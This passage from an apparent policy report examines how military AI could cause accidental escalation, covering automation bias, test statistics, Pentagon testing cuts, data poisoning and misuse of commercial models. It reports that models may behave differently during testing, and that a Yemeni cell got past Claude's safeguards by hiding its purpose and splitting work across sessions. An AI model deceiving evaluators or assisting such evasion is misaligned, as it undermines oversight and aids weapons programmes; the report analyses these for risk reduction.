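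Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that has been right for years have had little practice at doubting it. Explaining the system's output does not necessarily help. A later review, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs made users check the output independently, while overly simple or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

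A screen could therefore show the software's score along with what information was missing or inferred. For the Chinese ship, commanders would have known what to check if the screen had stated that the manifest did not identify the cargo, or that the claim about nuclear components was the chatbot's own inference.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another option is to make people record their own judgement before the machine shows its answer. Everyone in the two aircraft experiments had to do this, so the experiments cannot show whether it helps. It is not enough on its own, though, because civilians still followed wrong AI advice in almost a fifth of cases.

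More direct evidence comes from outside the military. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested 199 people on decisions about the nutritional content of meals. They compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs that made people think before accepting a suggestion, such as by asking them to make their own decision first. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Officers who find such a step annoying may click through it, particularly when they are tired.

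An initial judgement is most useful when it requires somebody to look at the evidence. If the analyst had first had to write down what the ship's manifest showed, they could have compared that with the chatbot's answer. For a missile alarm, the initial judgement may have to be a few words about what other sensors show. However, people may defend their first answer even when the machine is right.

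### Rejecting a correct warning

On the morning of 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii detected a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took their call assumed that these were American bombers due from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the officer had a plausible reason to dismiss an alarm. An armed force that praises Petrov without teaching officers how to check an alarm may encourage the mistake made in Hawaii.

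Distrust of the machine can also cause escalation when its output is reassuring. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes and the Iranian airliner, writing that the cruiser's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that identification. The US Navy's inquiry supports a somewhat narrower account. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the crew, under stress, acted on those incorrect reports.

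It is unclear how common this error is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups distrusted AI far more often than they trusted it wrongly. But these figures probably overstate distrust. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,560 trials. The paper's total of 1,592 is close to that, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. People who kept their answer in those trials did not reject any advice.

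Even so, Kahn and colleagues are right to treat the two errors separately. Teaching officers to suspect every output would reduce the number of false alarms they accept, but it could also make them ignore more real warnings. Exercises should therefore include both false alarms and real warnings, in an order officers cannot predict, and instructors should record how often officers reject each kind.

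## How do testing, data rules and monitoring reduce accidental escalation?

When a system makes fewer errors, less depends on an officer noticing them in time. Safety measures start when someone decides the system's purpose and continue until an armed force retires it. Most of them work best for common situations, but crises are rare, which limits what any test can show about them.

### Measures over a system's life

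| Measure | What people do | An accident it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Write down the tasks, places and conditions the system is for | A navy sends an armed vessel built to catch smugglers into disputed waters, where it fires on a rival's warship |
| Data rules | Record where data came from, check labels, remove outdated entries | Software reports a rival's yearly exercise as a mobilisation because its training data left out earlier exercises |
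| Testing and evaluation | Measure how often the system fails in the permitted conditions | A vessel classifies a searchlight in fog as an attack |
| Red teaming (simulated attempts to make a system fail) | Search for unusual combinations of events that cause a failure | A vessel fires when it loses its link just as another ship passes close by, a combination missing from the standard tests |
| Limits at deployment | Restrict area, time and targets to what the tests covered | After a navigation fault, a vessel continues its patrol in a neighbour's waters |
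| Monitoring | Log errors and compare them with the test results | Salt slowly clouds a camera, and false alarms increase for months until one comes during a crisis |
| Withdrawal | Stop using every copy of a faulty version | One vessel fires by mistake, and the next day another with the same software does too |

The other measures depend on defining the permitted use, because engineers can only test conditions that somebody has named. The Pentagon included this idea in the ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020. The reliability principle requires developers to define a system's uses, then test and monitor the system across them, as Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Code, Command, and Conflict*. The governability principle requires a way to deactivate the system.

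Data rules also matter after training, since the targeting database used for the Minab school strike was allegedly out of date. Testers need data the developer has never seen, because a developer who knows the test cases can tune the system to pass them.

Testing estimates how often a system fails, while red teaming looks for failures that ordinary tests would miss. A red team succeeds if it finds even one serious fault, but its work does not establish a failure rate, even when it finds no faults.

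Ordering a system's withdrawal is simple in peacetime, but in a crisis it may remove a whole fleet when commanders most want to use it. Commanders are more likely to withdraw the system if they can fall back on crewed ships or an older software version, and if they decided beforehand which failures would trigger withdrawal.

### Why crisis data are so thin

An image classifier learns whatever patterns separate the categories in its training pictures. If every tank in those pictures stands among trees, the classifier may rely partly on the trees to recognize tanks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such brittleness is hard to notice because a wrong answer may come with a high confidence score.

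A system's performance can also decline in settings where it used to work well, a problem engineers call drift. A rival may repaint its vehicles, buy new radars or change its patrol routes, while the model still reflects older data.

A crisis changes many of these things at once. Forces leave their bases, merchant ships stay away and operators start jamming. Few records of such days exist, and rivals hide some of the data testers need. For example, armed forces reserve certain radar modes for wartime so that nobody can record them beforehand.

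Simulations can fill part of the gap, but they only include events that their designers thought of. On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland reported a large missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. AI was not involved, but the designers had failed to account for these echoes, and the same kind of omission makes software brittle.

Data from a real war are of limited help in reducing accidental escalation. In August 2026 the United Kingdom became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks. The data should help software recognise Russian equipment. But approaching forces are far more likely to be about to attack in an open war than in a tense peace, so a model trained on wartime data may report attacks that are not happening when used in peacetime.

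### How often is an attack alarm right?

A warning system can be 99.9% accurate even if only about 1% of its alarms are correct, because attacks are rare. Suppose a system never misses an attack, and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 assessments made when there is no attack. If an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 assessments, the system will give about 100 false alarms for every correct one.

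If *p* is the share of assessments made during an attack and *f* is the false-alarm rate, an alarm from a detector that misses no attacks is correct with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With one assessment a day, the example implies a false alarm about every three years and an attack about every 270 years.

| Situation | Attack under way | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is right |
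|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Peacetime, with a tenfold better detector | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Peacetime, when two independent sensors agree | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, with the detector working as usual | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, with unfamiliar conditions causing more errors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

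A 1% chance of attack is still a thousand times higher than before the alarm. It justifies waking a commander and checking other sensors, but not launching missiles. In a crisis, officers have better reason to believe an alarm because an attack is more likely, but the system's brittleness can offset much of this advantage. Adding an independent second sensor helps far more than making the first ten times better, as long as different software interprets each one.

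### What 3,000 clean tests show

If an armed patrol vessel completes 3,000 simulated encounters without firing wrongly, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 encounters would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

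A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. If a navy has 50 such vessels and each meets another ship at close range twice a day, one of them would fire wrongly about every ten days. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 clean runs. A single failure would also raise the number of runs needed to support the original claim of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700.

The same limit applies to warning systems. A system that raised no alarms in 3,000 tests without an attack could still have a false alarm rate close to the one in the previous example, where only 1% of peacetime alarms were correct.

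The calculation also depends on the tests being independent and resembling real use. Simulating one foggy morning 3,000 times gives little evidence of how the system would perform in other kinds of fog. Testers can learn more from each run by concentrating on difficult conditions, but then the share of failures no longer shows how often the system would fail in ordinary service.

A new software version also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Engineers can reuse old results if they can show that the change did not affect the relevant part. That is much harder to show for a retrained neural network than for a few lines of hand-written code.

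### Faster fielding in the United States

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive requires a weapon that cannot stay within its operating constraints to break off the engagement or request further input from its operator. It also requires new testing after any change to how the system operates, including changes made through machine learning.

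In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy lists testing and evaluation among possible "blockers" and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. It sets a target of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". A month is long enough to run 3,000 automated tests at 100 a day, but probably too short for realistic exercises with the people who will use the model.

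On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered a revision of the directive on autonomous weapons, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). Gallego's office reported that the order gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego worried that the revision would shorten testing or reduce human judgement over the use of force. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline.

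A memo of 28 September on counter-drone systems gives an example of faster approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Under the memo, approvers should also grant interim permission where tests indicate low or manageable risk. The limit on repeat reviews avoids duplicated work, but its safety depends on what counts as a material change. A move to a new place should count, because a system that worked at a desert base may confuse birds, airliners and drones on a crowded coast.

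### Cuts to the people who test

The Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that, by law, no weapon can go into full production without the office's approval. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

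Sources differ on how many civilian posts there were before the order. CBS News gives 118 civilian employees, while the posts in a table from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, add up to 89. By either count, the order removed at least about two-thirds of the civilian posts.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, partly for ordinary reasons such as completed testing or cancellation. But the office covered only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to service, and its staff feared that the armed forces could use that route to avoid certain tests. Military Times adds that staff also reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare. Those gaps matter for escalation because jamming can cut an autonomous weapon off from its operator.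 A letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the office also lost senior civilians whose rank had helped it deal with programme leaders on more equal terms.

GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify any case of this. The cuts are therefore evidence of weaker checks, but any increase in accidents is still a prediction.

The Pentagon office that promotes responsible AI is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 steps in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. GAO also surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor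 their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has planned for the logs and staff it needs.

Some of these weaknesses are older than the current push for speed. In December 2025 GAO found that test policies for the Pentagon's largest programmes mostly left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. Federal agencies in general have struggled to evaluate AI continuously because the systems vary so much, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

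Not every recent change loosens the rules. Congress's defence act for fiscal 2026 includes a section on notification of waivers under the autonomous-weapons directive (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon began requiring developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and to have a person approve changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record the models and significant datasets they used, which should help them trace a fault after an accident.

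Hegseth has defended the overall direction, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument is reasonable where soldiers already face an enemy's drones, since people can die if a defence is delayed, and daily use soon exposes its faults. It is weaker for a weapon on a quiet border, because months of uneventful patrols would reveal little about how the weapon behaves in a confrontation, and its first serious failure could start a crisis.

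*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) proposes investing in automated test tools and keeping experienced testers to use them. Schmidt and Guertin both used to run the Pentagon's test office, so their support for it is unsurprising. But they also welcome faster software development and point out that AI can already generate test cases. Speed and safety would conflict less if the Pentagon used AI to test software as fast as it uses AI to build it.

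### Britain and NATO

Britain's 2024 directive on defence AI, JSP 936, covers a system's whole life, including its data, testing and operation. The defence ministry is also piloting its AI Model Arena to test models. In autumn 2026, War on the Rocks nevertheless urged the new British government to invest in guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency about how it introduces AI.

Reliance on foreign suppliers makes such a policy harder to carry out. The strongest models Britain can use come from American companies, and British evaluators' access to them depends on trust and goodwill. If a company refused access or changed a model without notice, the evaluators could only examine what the finished product did.

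NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for a shared system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation across the alliance, using a network of test centres. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven within six months of defining its requirement, which it called one of the quickest purchases in its history. Member states still test their own weapons, so two allied ships on the same patrol may carry software that passed very different tests.

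### Models without a fixed list of uses

Testers can list most of the situations in which a missile-warning system will operate, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose language model. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to such models at every classification level. Its users grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million the following June, according to a Pentagon official in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*.

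A model is hard to test partly because people use it for different tasks. One person may use it to shorten a memo and another to interpret a ship's manifest, as in the case that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese vessel. The right answer can also be hard to define. A tester can check whether a summary has lost the word "unconfirmed", but it is harder to judge whether a show of force was good advice. Small changes in wording altered the models' choices in several wargames, so a good result with one prompt does not guarantee a good result with another.

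War on the Rocks concludes that predicting where a model will end up is nearly impossible but essential to try, and that even rigorous, continuous testing will not rule out harm. AI companies have also reported deceptive behaviour by their own models. If a model behaves differently during testing, a test with no failures is weaker evidence than the rule of three implies.

Approving a model for particular tasks is more practical than approving it for everything. A headquarters could allow a model to summarise reports and run the same few thousand test cases on every new version before staff can use it. It could also keep a sample of real questions and answers and have specialists check them for errors. Staff will still find other uses, so the headquarters also needs a rule that, whatever the model is used for, nobody may order an alert, a boarding or a strike based on a chatbot's claim until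 somebody has checked the original source.

### Sharing methods without sharing secrets

Rival navies could agree on a test method without sharing their data or results. The method might set the number of simulated encounters, the range of weather, the kinds of warning signal and the number of failures allowed. Each navy would test its own vessels, using an invented coastline and ships. Both sides would benefit, because one navy's faulty vessel endangers the other's sailors first.

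Disclosing even a test method can help a rival. If a navy tests mainly in shallow tropical straits, the rival can infer where it expects to fight. A rival that knows the whole protocol can also look for conditions the tests omit. A generic protocol avoids most of these risks, but it would catch only common faults.

Governments have shared safety ideas with rivals before. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. They could explain why the locks were useful without revealing how to open them.

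The Pentagon has removed 25 years of annual weapon-test reports from public view, according to Lebanon24, which relays a report by Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and identify American weaknesses. This concern is reasonable for test results on particular weapons, but it hardly applies to general test methods.

Allies can go further. Su and colleagues note that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have worked on running common algorithms on several of their systems under the AUKUS partnership. But they expect most work on military data to remain national, because governments want to protect secrets and keep any advantage they have.

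### How far the civilian nuclear model transfers

Su and colleagues suggest civilian nuclear safety as a possible model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes common safety standards, and foreign specialists inspect power plants at the host government's invitation. Under a 1994 convention, states also review each other's safety reports.

This system of review suits reactors better than weapons. A power company loses little when foreign engineers find a fault in its cooling system, but an armed force that reveals a fault in its targeting software may be helping an enemy. Reactors also change slowly, so a review can remain useful for years, while a review of a language model could be out of date in a month.

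The obstacles are greater for AI in nuclear forces. Su and colleagues point out that obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty limit how far states can work together on nuclear weapon systems. Data audits would have to stay within each government, or at most among a few close partners such as Britain and the United States, which have had a nuclear cooperation agreement since 1958. Inspectors have also traditionally relied on physical evidence, and software leaves much less of it.

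Even so, states with and without nuclear weapons have cooperated on sensitive technical problems. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has brought together about 30 countries since 2014, and Su and colleagues think its work could help states build confidence when they cannot share all their information.

Incident reporting may be the easiest part to copy from nuclear safety. Since 1990, nuclear authorities have had a seven-level scale that lets a government tell others how serious an event is before anyone knows the full cause. Rivals could agree on a similar scale for military AI without disclosing any code. It would also give the United States and China a threshold for using their planned incident channel.

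## How do security measures keep attackers from causing escalation?

An attacker can look for an input that testers missed while checking for faults that occur by themselves, and present it in the middle of a crisis. Specialists sort attacks by whether they damage integrity (data and output are correct), confidentiality (outsiders cannot read them) or availability (the system works when needed). In SIPRI's paper on nuclear escalation, Chernavskikh and Palayer link the loss of each to a different danger. Corrupted software may produce a wrong threat assessment, stolen data may expose forces, and a disabled system may delay a response at a crucial moment.

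### Corrupted, stolen and missing data

An attacker can tamper with a model's training data, the live data it receives or the objects its sensors observe. Puscas's *AI and International Security* describes an experiment in which changes too small for a person to notice made software classify a stop sign as a yield sign. In another, researchers hid military aircraft from detection software by adding patterned patches to aerial images, but they did not test the patches on a real plane. Heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a representative of Spain's National Cryptologic Center warned about poisoned data sets at the A Coruña summit.

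An intruder could change the labels in an army's training data so that its software mistakes a common type of truck for a missile launcher. If a neighbouring state sent a relief convoy of these trucks to a flooded border region months later, the software could report with high confidence that launchers were moving forward, and the army might put its own missiles on alert.

Tampering can also hide a real problem. Stuxnet, the virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, showed operators normal readings while the machines failed. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that an attacker could similarly tailor what senior decision makers see. Leaders who discover such a deception may also stop believing screens that correctly show no attack.

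Stolen location data endangers forces that depend on hiding. If a command network stores the positions of mobile launchers, an intruder who copies them knows where to strike. An owner who discovers the theft may feel pressure to move the launchers, or to fire them first. Forces can also be located without a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an actor linked to Iran who used Claude to track US naval forces from public sources, including photograph captions and transponder identifiers.

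Stealing a drone's technology can also help attackers deceive the drone later, because it can show them how the drone recognises targets. According to Anthropic, Russian-speaking hackers stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.

Attacks on availability take away information that might have calmed a commander. In February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted the Viasat satellite network. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States attributed it to Russia (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025), and SIPRI (2026) considers Ukrainian military communications the probable target. A Ukrainian officer who took the outage for the start of an assault would have been right. Officers elsewhere know this, so if their own systems fail during a crisis, they may assume an attack has begun even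 when the cause is a power cut.

### When spying looks like preparation for a nuclear strike

An intrusion into an early-warning network that serves both conventional and nuclear forces can cause the same confusion as a missile strike on a shared radar. The intruder may want only to help its conventional missiles get through, but the rival may interpret the intrusion as preparation for a nuclear strike.

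Cyber spying is hard to distinguish from sabotage. Acton points out that finding out what a piece of malware can do may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if the malware can only copy data, the intruder could later send something more harmful through the same opening. Unlike a government photographed by a satellite, the target also learns that at least some of its defences have failed.

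Chinese or Russian leaders might conclude that Washington was about to take away their ability to retaliate. American leaders are more confident that their forces would survive, but they might think Moscow was weakening US missile defences before a nuclear attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review explicitly raised the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems.

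An intruder may enter a nuclear network by accident, because malware can spread beyond its target and planners can rarely test it on the real network beforehand. The Viasat attack, for example, also cut remote access to thousands of wind turbines in Germany. Acton adds that a government could suspect an attack when there is none. If an ageing component fails during a crisis, the operators responsible for it have a reason to blame hackers.

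*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame without AI to examine how people respond to such weaknesses. Its 580 players formed 115 teams. The researchers varied whether each team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether the rival could hack the team's. In the more severe scenario, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

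No team without a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, however vulnerable its own system was. Among teams with a cyber weapon, 21% used nuclear weapons if their own system was secure and 11% if it was vulnerable. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of one. These percentages represent only about eight teams. Players learned from an intelligence report that the rival could hack them. They did not discover an intrusion in progress, so the game did not test the misreading that worries Acton.

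The result still gives states another reason to protect their command systems. A rival that doubts its hack will work has less reason to gamble on a first strike. Poor security can also lead a state to weaken its protection against accidents. Vulnerable teams took other risky measures, such as giving lower-level commanders authority to launch or automating the launch. Acton similarly fears that a state might remove the electronic locks from its nuclear weapons so that hackers can't use them to block an authorised launch.

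### How a third party could set two rivals against each other

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had entered its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

A similar mistake could happen between nuclear-armed states even if no one wants to provoke a war. China, North Korea and Russia all have reasons to probe American nuclear networks, so American officials could find one country's malware during a crisis with another. Intruders often plant malware in peacetime and leave it dormant. A dispute that began last week, for example, is little evidence of who planted malware eight months ago, but officials under pressure may still blame the country they are in dispute with.

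A third party could also cause escalation deliberately. Puscas describes a case in which an outsider alters the categories in a combat drone's recognition software so that it labels civilian buses as military vehicles. The operators trust the high confidence score and approve the strike. The strike would look like a deliberate attack on civilians to the victims' government, and the drone's owner might not know for days that anyone had tampered with it.

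AI makes it harder to identify who is behind an attack. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible. Anthropic says this no longer works, because individual hackers and criminals now run campaigns that recently required many skilled people. Fabricated evidence adds to the confusion, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warns that there can now be too many realistic fake images, feeds and accounts for anyone to sort out the truth in time.

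### What the defences can do

| Defence | How it can prevent escalation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, which limits who can read or change data, models and settings | An intruder with one stolen password cannot relabel trucks as launchers | Insiders, and attacks that change only what a camera sees |
| Protected data and supply chains | Staff can trace a suspicious model or part and stop using it | Tampering that happened before the first check |
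| Separate sources | Radar operators can report that no missiles are coming when a satellite feed shows hundreds | An attacker who reaches both sources through a shared network |
| Manual fallback | A headquarters that loses its software can telephone its radar stations before it orders an alert | Slower work, and staff who have not practised it |
| Agreed restraint | Officers find fewer intrusions that they could misread | Third parties, and rivals that cheat |

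Supply chains are difficult to protect because developers often adapt a model that another organisation has trained, and a hidden change in the original may pass to every product based on it. An army therefore has to check the model's origin as well as its own data.

Fixing a weakness in a model can also take longer than fixing ordinary software, because engineers may have to retrain the model on examples of the attack. Puscas reports that retraining can leave the model open to other attacks and that experts compare the process to a game of "whack-a-mole". Attackers also adapt to defences. The Russian-speaking group that stole the drone software used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it.

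Sometimes the best protection is to hold less data. Only the crew of an American ballistic-missile submarine on patrol knows where it is, so an attacker cannot steal its position from a headquarters computer. Acton suggests that armed forces could similarly stop tracking their mobile launchers after they disperse. Commanders would then find it harder to supervise the crews, which is a serious drawback if they need to call them back.

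Manual fallback gives leaders of nuclear forces a reason to wait. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at most delay a state's use of its weapons, since the state would eventually find a way to send orders without electronics. Leaders who have practised sending orders this way know that if their screens go blank, they don't have to act immediately, because they will still be able to act later.

Rivals could also share launch data for each other to compare with their own warnings. In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share data on missile launches around the clock. According to NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), the plan failed because of disputes over taxes, liability and missile defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* reports that in 2026 the United States proposed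 launch notifications among the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, but had not won agreement by May. A list of expected launches would help officers recognise a false alarm, provided it reached them through a channel the attacker did not control.

### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

The NTI report grew out of talks between American and Russian experts in 2020 and 2021. It proposes that both governments stop interfering with each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems, stop spying inside these networks, and refuse to help anyone else do either. Any cyber operation that might disrupt another state's nuclear deterrent would need approval from the same officials who can order the use of nuclear weapons.

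Giving up espionage may be the hardest part. NTI argues that the lost intelligence would make little difference to either side. But Acton thinks spying inside these networks may reveal things no other method can, and points out that a state has defensive reasons to watch for signs of an imminent launch. If he is right, intelligence agencies will resist a complete ban. The approval rule looks more achievable, since a government can adopt it alone and keep the option to spy. It would also bring the decision to someone who has to consider how the rival might react. Officers who plan cyber operations rarely have the training to judge this.

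Governments would also have to decide which systems the promise covers. A narrow list would leave out shared satellites and radars, where a misunderstanding is especially likely, but a broad list would tempt each side to declare its conventional systems nuclear to protect them.

NTI also wants states to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage nuclear command or warning systems. That exception may help deter such attacks, but it keeps the threat of nuclear retaliation in the case where misidentifying the attacker would do the most harm.

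Diplomatic texts on military AI concentrate on self-protection. Of the five that Su and colleagues compared, only the 2024 Blueprint explicitly addressed adversarial attacks. The 2026 REAIM text also does so, covering cyber threats and the manipulation of data, models and outputs. It calls on states to protect the integrity, availability and confidentiality of data against poisoning, including by terrorist groups, but contains no promise not to interfere with rivals' systems.

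### Keeping military AI from armed groups and reckless users

The 2026 text mentions terrorists as possible attackers but contains no measure to stop them from acquiring military AI. Security Council resolution 1540, which bans helping armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction, is a possible model. But the only missiles it covers are those specially designed to carry such weapons, so it does not cover software for a conventional rocket.

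Export controls have a similar gap. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee agree on which nuclear-related goods need a licence, and Su and colleagues note that the lists include some AI-related hardware and software. But these controls work best on shipped goods, and a customer can use an AI model over the internet.

Anthropic's report describes how a cell in northern Yemen, which the Houthi movement mostly controls, used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but others got through, partly because the cell hid its purpose and divided the work among separate sessions.

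The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts and shared what it knew with public and private partners, but the cell had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

The failed test suggests that software was not enough. A missile programme still needs engines, materials and test flights, so controls on physical goods remain useful. AI can also help people evade those controls. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European-made goods. Each request looked like ordinary office work, which made the scheme hard to detect.

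Besides armed groups, small teams of developers are a concern. A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to develop software for a drone swarm that could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real hardware. If an armed group launched such a weapon across a border, the country attacked might blame the state it suspected of supplying the weapon, as Israel and the United States have long blamed Iran for Houthi missiles.

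A version of resolution 1540 for AI could regulate conduct as well as goods by requiring states to outlaw AI assistance to armed groups' weapons programmes and to make suppliers check suspicious customers and report them. These laws would reach companies that run models on their own servers, but could do little about models that people had already downloaded.

### What secrecy hides from rivals

Armed forces keep the details of their AI secret because those details could help an attacker. But a rival that knows nothing about a system may overestimate it. For example, the rival may fear that the software can track its mobile launchers, when the software actually loses them in bad weather. The owner could correct this mistake only by revealing a weakness, and may prefer to let the rival worry.

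Secrecy also makes an incident harder to explain. If a navy admits that hackers took over one of its vessels, it reveals that its defences failed, perhaps before it has secured the rest of the fleet. It could reveal less by first saying only that it did not order the vessel's actions, and explaining later how the hackers got in.

A state that can break into a rival's command system has to hide this ability, because the rival would close the opening as soon as it learned of it. The attacker usually cannot fully test its method either. Its leaders may therefore enter a crisis with the kind of untested confidence that preceded nuclear use in Schneider's wargame.

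### Dependence on a foreign supplier

A country that buys military AI abroad may get better software than it could build, but it depends on the supplier and the supplier's government. The government could order the company to suspend service, or the company could object to how the customer uses its product. In the Anthropic case, an American court accepted the mere possibility of harmful updates as a reason to exclude an American supplier. A foreign customer has at least as much reason to worry about such updates and less influence over the company.

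Dependence on a foreign supplier can lead to escalation because the cause of an interruption is unclear. If a country's decision-support system stops working during a border crisis, the supplier may have had a technical fault, the supplier's government may have cut the service to apply pressure, or the neighbour may have attacked the system. Officers who cannot quickly reach the supplier may assume that the neighbour is responsible.

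Keeping a copy of the model on the country's own computers would prevent a remote shutdown. The Chinese army had this advantage when it adapted Meta's public model. But the owner of a copy has to secure and update it alone, and cannot be sure that nobody tampered with the original. Building its own model would give a country more control, though few states could match the leading companies. Most buyers could more realistically keep a local copy, sign a contract that requires notice of every change, and practice regularly without the software.

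Allies that use the same supplier can exchange data more easily, but they are also exposed to the same weaknesses. An intruder who corrupts the common system could show several headquarters the same false information, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

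## Would states keep these guardrails, and could others check?

A government benefits from protecting its data or training its officers better even if no other country does the same. Guardrails that slow a force down, such as requiring an officer to approve each strike, are harder to keep, because a rival that drops them may win the first exchange. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, write that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage. That worry is hard to dispel if neither can tell whether the other is keeping its promises.

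### When restraint pays for itself

Suppose countries A and B each choose between supervised weapons, which wait for a person's approval, and automated ones, which act faster. In each cell of the table, A's score comes first. *r* is the loss a country expects from mistakes by its own automated weapons.

| | B keeps supervision | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps supervision** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *r* |
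| **A automates** | 4 − *r*, 0 | 2 − *r*, 2 − *r* |

If automated weapons never made mistakes, *r* would be 0. A would then do better to automate whether or not B did, scoring 4 instead of 3 if B supervised its weapons and 2 instead of 0 if B automated them. B faces the same choice, so both automate and score 2, although both would have scored 3 with supervision. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the Dutch defence minister described at the A Coruña summit.

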